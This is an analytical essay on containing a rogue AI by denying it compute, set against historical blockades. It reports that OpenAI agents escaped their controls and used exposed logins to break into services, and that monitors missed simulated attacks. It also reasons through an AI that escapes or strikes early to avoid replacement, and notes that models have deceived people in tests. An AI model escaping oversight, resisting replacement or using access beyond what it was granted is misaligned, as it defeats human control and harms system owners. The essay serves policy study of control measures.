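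Using other people's accounts is the best documented of these adaptations. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) reports that they were active on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four public services. METR, a research nonprofit that investigated the attack, thought its main purpose was to find out how a test was scored. The attack is evidence that the agents could get into computers they had no right to use, but not that they were looking for somewhere to survive.

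A contained system could also recover as soon as people turned the machines back on. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat for good. If people relaxed containment before neutralising the system, they would face the same threat again. The Allies had a similar problem at Leuna, but the Germans needed weeks of repairs before the plant could produce much again. Starting a stored copy of an AI on a working machine would take far less time.

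### How quickly could copies recover?

Suppose authorities remove a fraction r of a system's copies at once, and the number of survivors then grows by a fraction g each week. The system returns to its original size after:

$$t=\frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-r}\right)}{\ln(1+g)}\ \text{weeks}$$

If authorities remove 95% of the copies, the survivors must multiply by 20 to restore their original number. If they double every week (g = 1), this takes 4.3 weeks. Removing 99% would delay recovery by only another 2.3 weeks.

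They could also keep removing copies. If they remove a fraction r every week, the number of copies changes by a factor of (1 + g)(1 − r). It falls only if:

$$r>\frac{g}{1+g}$$

The table shows how much depends on the growth rate.

| Weekly growth | Recovery from a 95% loss | Share to remove each week to stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61 weeks | 4.8% |
| 10% | 31 weeks | 9.1% |
| 25% | 13 weeks | 20% |
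| 100% | 4.3 weeks | 50% |

An AI that is short of compute may take far longer than a week to double its number of copies. Copying software is quick, but each new copy needs a machine to run on. If authorities deleted 95% of the copies and left the machines available, the remaining copies could refill them, but if the authorities also shut down the machines, the remaining copies would have to find new ones.

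Paying for machines would also limit how fast a rogue AI could multiply. Suppose each copy needs a server with eight chips, at an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, or $2,688 a week. For the number of copies to double every week, each copy would have to earn $5,376, enough to rent its own server and one more. If each earned only 10% more than its rent, the number of copies would grow by 10% a week. More copies would also compete for the same paid work. A system that broke into machines would pay no rent, but it would keep losing copies as the owners discovered them.

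Customer checks and chip tracking would lower g, while finding and deleting copies would raise r. If authorities remove 20% of copies each week and the rest double, the total still grows by 60% a week. If customer checks cut the growth of the remaining copies to 10% a week, the total shrinks by 12% a week, and 95% of the copies are gone after about 23 weeks. Denial and direct attack therefore strengthen each other, as in the earlier example of an army losing tanks.

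### Could better methods make up for lost chips?

A system that loses compute might recover by using the rest more efficiently. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year and a fraction f of the original compute remains, the improvement offsets the loss after:

$$t=\frac{\ln(1/f)}{\ln a}\ \text{years}$$

If a rogue AI loses 90% of its computing power, efficiency has to rise tenfold to make up the loss. This takes 2.1 years at the threefold annual improvement used earlier for the chip controls, or 1.3 years at an illustrative faster rate of sixfold a year.

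Those rates assume that research continues as usual. But AI companies find better methods partly by running large numbers of experiments, and a system with a tenth of its former compute could run far fewer. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to effective compute, meaning the chips that remain multiplied by any gain in efficiency. Research then starts at a tenth of its normal speed and accelerates as methods improve. Full recovery takes:

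$$t=\frac{1/f-1}{\ln a}\ \text{years}$$

This gives 8.2 years for a threefold rate and 5.0 years for a sixfold one. The real delay would probably fall between the two sets of figures, because some ideas need little computing and a rogue system could copy methods that companies publish. The system would still need enough compute to apply them, and many improvements reduce the computing needed to train a new model but don't help an existing one run on fewer chips.

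Improving efficiency also makes the authorities' job harder every year. If a dangerous system needs 1,000 chips today and requirements fall threefold a year, it will need about 111 in two years, or about 28 if they fall sixfold a year. Many more places have 28 advanced chips than have 1,000. Barnett and colleagues hope that governments could leave personal computers alone, but accept that controls might have to cover them if requirements fell far enough.

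### Why denial could work better than it did against countries

An AI needs computing power continuously. Germany could draw on its stocks of fuel and ball bearings for months, but a running copy of an AI stops as soon as its machine loses power. A sudden cutoff would therefore be more effective than almost any blockade, as long as it reached every running copy. But it wouldn't destroy stored copies, which could be run again later, whereas soldiers starve if they go without food for long enough.

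Governments would also control the supply from the start. They could send an official to a data centre or telephone its owner, whereas the Allies had to fight their way to Germany's fuel plants. The United States brought the same advantage to the blockade of Germany in 1917. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they occupy big buildings and use a lot of electricity.

Very few factories make new chips, which gives governments another point of control. Barnett and colleagues propose a moratorium on making advanced AI chips, partly because rival states could easily verify it. If compute would otherwise grow tenfold in two years, a moratorium would keep nine-tenths of that total from being built. It would do very little in the first week of an emergency, because chips already in service would keep running.

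A rogue AI might also have no equivalent of the civilian sector that absorbed losses in wartime Germany. If it used nearly all its compute to survive and pursue its aims, it would have little to spare. This advantage for those denying it compute is uncertain, because Olson's argument applies to any user that does some things of little value. For example, a system running a thousand copies of itself could stop the hundred least useful ones first.

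### Why it could work worse

Cutting off a rogue AI's computing power could harm the attacker's own population, because hospitals, banks, food distributors and government offices all depend on data centres, networks and electricity. Governments under blockade had to shift the hardship onto their civilians, but a rogue AI running on shared infrastructure would not need to, because the shutdown itself would harm people. The more computers the AI had spread to, the more harm a complete cutoff would do.

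Officials would also have to notice the problem in time. OpenAI says its new monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Once alerted, staff must pause the suspicious activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That is very fast by government standards, but it depends on the alarm going off. Axios reports that in tests, Anthropic's automated monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so these figures don't show how often the system would miss attacks in ordinary use.

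If a company fails to notice that its AI has escaped, the government may need days to work out what has happened. In four exercises in 2025, RAND asked current and former officials and analysts to advise the president during an imaginary cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that the participants wanted very different responses depending on who was responsible. They would prepare for war if China had attacked, but would need China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI had done it. In the scenario, the attacker was identified a week later, and by then the AI had spread around the world.

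Participants in every exercise doubted that the United States could shut down enough affected systems. Many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. The AI was already everywhere in the scenario they were given, so their pessimism is weak evidence of how likely such a spread is. Their doubts about American preparations are better evidence, because many participants had worked in the agencies that would respond. They still agreed that some measures were worth taking whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised.

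People might also help the AI for money, because they believed in its cause, or without knowing it. If Anyone Builds It suggests that an AI might find refuge in a rogue state's data centre. A single country with large data centres could keep a rogue AI running, as South Africa kept Rhodesia going, though the country's leaders would be taking an enormous risk.

Kill switches could also create new dangers. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims that a kill switch would cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. The general worry is reasonable, because a switch that can turn off a country's AI systems is an obvious target for an enemy or a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher wants automatic switches to disconnect a system whenever someone tampers with them. That would stop an AI from disabling the switch, but it would let an attacker cause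 an outage by tampering. Local switches that someone must operate in person would be safer but slower to use.

On balance, denying computing power to a rogue AI should work better than most historical campaigns if the AI still runs in only a few known places, because the owners of the computers could cut off its whole supply at once, before it had any reserves. If it has spread to many countries and many small machines, denial would probably work worse, because copies could recover quickly and much of the harm would fall on people.

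### Could the threat of a cutoff make an AI act sooner?

Japan attacked in 1941 partly because its leaders could calculate when their oil would run out. A capable AI could make a similar calculation if it learned that its compute would soon disappear. It could learn this from a public law, its developer's plans or the first stages of a gradual shutdown.

Some systems might have a reason to act early even if nobody threatened their compute. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical AI that expects to be replaced by a successor with different goals. It decides that trying to design the successor is too risky, so it escapes to keep pursuing its own goals. Gruetzemacher also thinks that a system expecting replacement might take significant risks. AI companies replace their models often, so announcing a cutoff might strengthen an existing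 incentive to act early.

Timing matters because protections take years to build. Suppose a system values success at 100, defeat at 0 and quietly accepting replacement at 10. By the inequality used for Japan, it acts only if its chance of success is above 10%. Suppose that chance is 30% now and will fall to 5% once governments can track every large group of chips. The finished tracking scheme would deter the system, but announcing it gives the system a reason to act before the scheme is ready.

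This is a good argument for building the controls before anyone has an AI capable of defeating them. A later system would gain nothing by hurrying, because the controls would already be in place. Barnett and colleagues also want the infrastructure built early, mainly because chips will become harder to track as their number grows.

Gradual escalation during an emergency is harder to defend. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic switches for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too quickly for people to follow, but recommends a series of increasingly severe steps for a hostile AI, with higher officials approving each one. This protects society from a drastic mistake, but each step also gives the AI warning of the next and time to copy itself elsewhere. Closing every suspected data centre at the same time would give less warning than closing them one by one, and would do much less harm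 than cutting off a region's electricity.

### Could a cornered AI prefer to bargain?

An AI with little chance of escape might choose to comply. Gruetzemacher argues that stronger infrastructure and well-prepared responses would deter attempts to take control by making them harder to plan. In the example above, a system with a 5% chance of success would do better to accept replacement. Unlike Japan's army, it might also have no territory or prestige to defend.

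A rogue AI may not value continued operation very highly. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that more resources or more time running could help a system achieve many goals, but that this depends on the goal and on the limits placed on the system. They do not assume that every capable AI would seek power or resist attempts to stop it.

A bargain would require an offer as well as a threat. Pape's objection to permanent embargoes applies here, since a system that expects people to delete it whatever it does has nothing to gain by complying. Its developer could instead promise to keep a stored copy or let it do limited work under supervision. The system would have to care about such an offer and believe it. In the RAND exercises, the rogue AI never communicated, and participants wanted to better understand what might motivate it so that they could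 try to talk to it.

Governments would also have trouble checking that the system had kept its side of a bargain. One copy could cooperate while others stayed hidden, and researchers have already seen models deceive people in tests. The system would have the most reason to accept an offer before it had spread, but its operators could usually switch it off at that point. Governments would need a bargain most once the system had spread widely, when it would have less reason to accept one.
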